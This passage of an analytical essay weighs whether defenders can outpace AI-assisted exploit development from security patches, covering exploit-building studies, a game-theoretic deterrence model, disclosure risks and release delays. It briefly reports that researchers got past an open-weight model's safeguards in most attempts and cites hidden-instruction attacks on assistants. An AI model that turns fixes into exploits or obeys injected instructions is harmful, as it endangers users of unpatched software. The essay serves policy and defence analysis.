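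The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Chrome, despite another $100,000 or so of computing. So GLM-5.3 can't yet turn every fix into an attack, although a stronger open-weight model might do better.

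Closed source code offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model built complete attacks from eight of them. It also built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox patches.

Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Suppose fixes enter the public code evenly through the week and ship with the next release. An attacker who needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit can then have it ready before the release for five fixes in every seven. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but this helps less if attackers can use a model to work out the flaw from the fix itself. Ament and colleagues suggest also keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to users faster.

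### When does an attack stop paying?

Defenders don't need to win every race if attacking becomes unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate when that happens. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender moves first and buys the ability to find and remove flaws before anyone exploits them, at a rate m, and to repair the system after a break-in, at a rate μ.

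The attacker then chooses how much effort, a, to spend searching. Each unit costs c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds a flaw, and every unit of time inside the system is worth v. The attacker gets there before the defender with probability ra/(ra + m) and stays for 1/μ on average, so the expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

The first bit of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort earns less. If even the first unit earns no more than it costs, the attacker does nothing. That is the case when

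m × μ ≥ vr/c

Below that threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). In the paper's example, v is 4 and the other quantities are 1, so the threshold is 4 and the chance of a break-in is 50 per cent. If the defender doubles both rates, the attacks stop. But if an open-weight model then cuts the cost of an attack to a quarter, the threshold rises to 16 and the chance of a break-in returns to 50 per cent.

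Deterrence also has to be worth its price. Let κ be the cost of one more unit of m, η the cost of one more unit of μ, and L the defender's loss for each unit of time that the attacker is inside. Writing θ for the threshold vr/c and m₀ for the starting value of m, Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender should pay for full deterrence only if

κ ≤ L/(2θ) or η ≤ L × m₀²/(2θ²)

When L is 8 and attacks are expensive (θ = 4), the defender should buy deterrence if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. If attacks cost a quarter as much, these limits fall to 0.25 for discovery and about 0.016 for repair. A defender considering only its own costs can therefore be right to tolerate more break-ins as attacks get cheaper. If it doesn't count harm to other people among its losses, as hospitals usually don't, it will stop buying deterrence too soon.

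Spending on both discovery and faster repair is often cheaper than spending on only one. In one of the paper's examples, deterrence costs 2.58 units with both and 3.40 with discovery alone. Faster repair also shortens the break-ins that still happen.

The model fits patching only loosely. It was designed for attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, and its numbers are illustrative. It treats finding a flaw and removing it as a single act, so a reported flaw that sits in a maintainer's queue adds nothing to m. It has only one defender and one attacker, which leaves out attackers who switch to an easier victim and users who never install the patch.

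### Why might defenders still win?

Before releasing software, a company can scan its code with the strongest model it can get. A flaw removed at that stage has a protection time of zero, because no user has to install a fix. This advantage grows as new code replaces old, and it doesn't depend on a lead of any particular length, as long as attackers have no better model than the company does.

Old flaws are also finite. Majumdar and Chavan show that if a program has N flaws and each one left has at least a chance ε of being found and fixed every round, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

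N × (1 − ε)^t

If a program has 1,000 flaws and its maintainer has a 5 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one in any week (invented figures), the maintainer can be 95 per cent sure of having removed them all after 193 weeks. At 20 per cent a week, it takes about 44 weeks. One fix can also remove a whole family of flaws, as Mozilla's frozen objects did, which shortens the wait further. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is similarly optimistic: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But these estimates assume that every fix works and no later update undoes it. One of PHP's October fixes was incomplete, and most programs keep gaining new code.

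Open-weight models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 for each task it solved reliably, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. A maintainer who can't access a restricted model can run an open-weight one without asking permission.

VulnCheck's figure of 1.4 per cent for the share of vulnerabilities exploited is the best evidence that the surge in discoveries hasn't yet led to a similar surge in attacks, because that share has stayed about the same. But more than 100,000 vulnerabilities entered the record by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, so a steady share means the number exploited has also more than doubled.

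### Why might they lose?

Some systems, such as websites running versions of PHP that the project no longer updates, have no protection time. The finite-flaws argument doesn't apply to them because nobody is removing the flaws.

Private disclosure can also break down, as it did at the end for PHP. If a maintainer warns 50 companies and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking (again, invented figures), the chance that at least one leaks is about 40 per cent. Warning fewer companies would reduce the risk but leave more computers unprotected on release day.

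InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that secrecy can fail even when nobody leaks, since AI agents can assemble an attack from scattered public clues. According to a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, his remedies include developing fixes in private, releasing continuously and virtual patching, which blocks malicious traffic before it reaches the faulty program. Cloudflare used virtual patching for PHP, and it is the only one of these remedies that protects a site whose owner does nothing.

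### What would buy more time?

Giving defenders early access directly lengthens their lead. Just Security argues that early access suits cybersecurity especially well, because the ability to find flaws helps defenders patch them almost as readily as it helps attackers exploit them. Project Glasswing gave its partners nearly five months of access before GLM-5.3's weights were due for release. Mozilla used the time well, but overloaded open-source maintainers patched far fewer flaws than Anthropic reported to them.

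Restricting a model also carries risks for the defenders the restriction is meant to help. In June 2026 US export controls cut off defenders' access to Claude Mythos 5 for about two weeks, after which roughly 100 vetted American organisations got it back, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. That month Uren (2026) prematurely argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In July UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By the end of August open-weight models had come much closer to closing the gap.

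The US government's voluntary framework lets officials examine top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains. This access would help if officials passed the flaws they found to maintainers, but at the Glasswing pace maintainers would patch fewer than 100 of them in 30 days. The framework also can't make a Chinese lab wait before publishing weights.

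In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. So small an effect is plausible for one company acting alone, since its smaller-scale research and its competitors' work would continue. The estimate is a modelled guess, and it can't be used to work out how much time a pause by every leading lab would gain.

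Delays and faster repairs are partly interchangeable. At about three patches a day, a three-day delay allows time for about ten more patches, and a 90-day delay about 290. Doubling the maintainers' pace for six months would produce as many extra patches as a six-month delay, and nobody would have to agree to stop training. Delay is more valuable to a water plant, because 90 days might include the winter week when it can safely stop a pump.

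Delaying the release of open weights would also lengthen defenders' lead. Z.ai voluntarily held its weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, which shows that a Chinese lab will sometimes do this. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, and nobody can recall weights after people download them. A longer delay would help most if defenders used it to protect old devices, starting with those they can move off the public internet in an afternoon.
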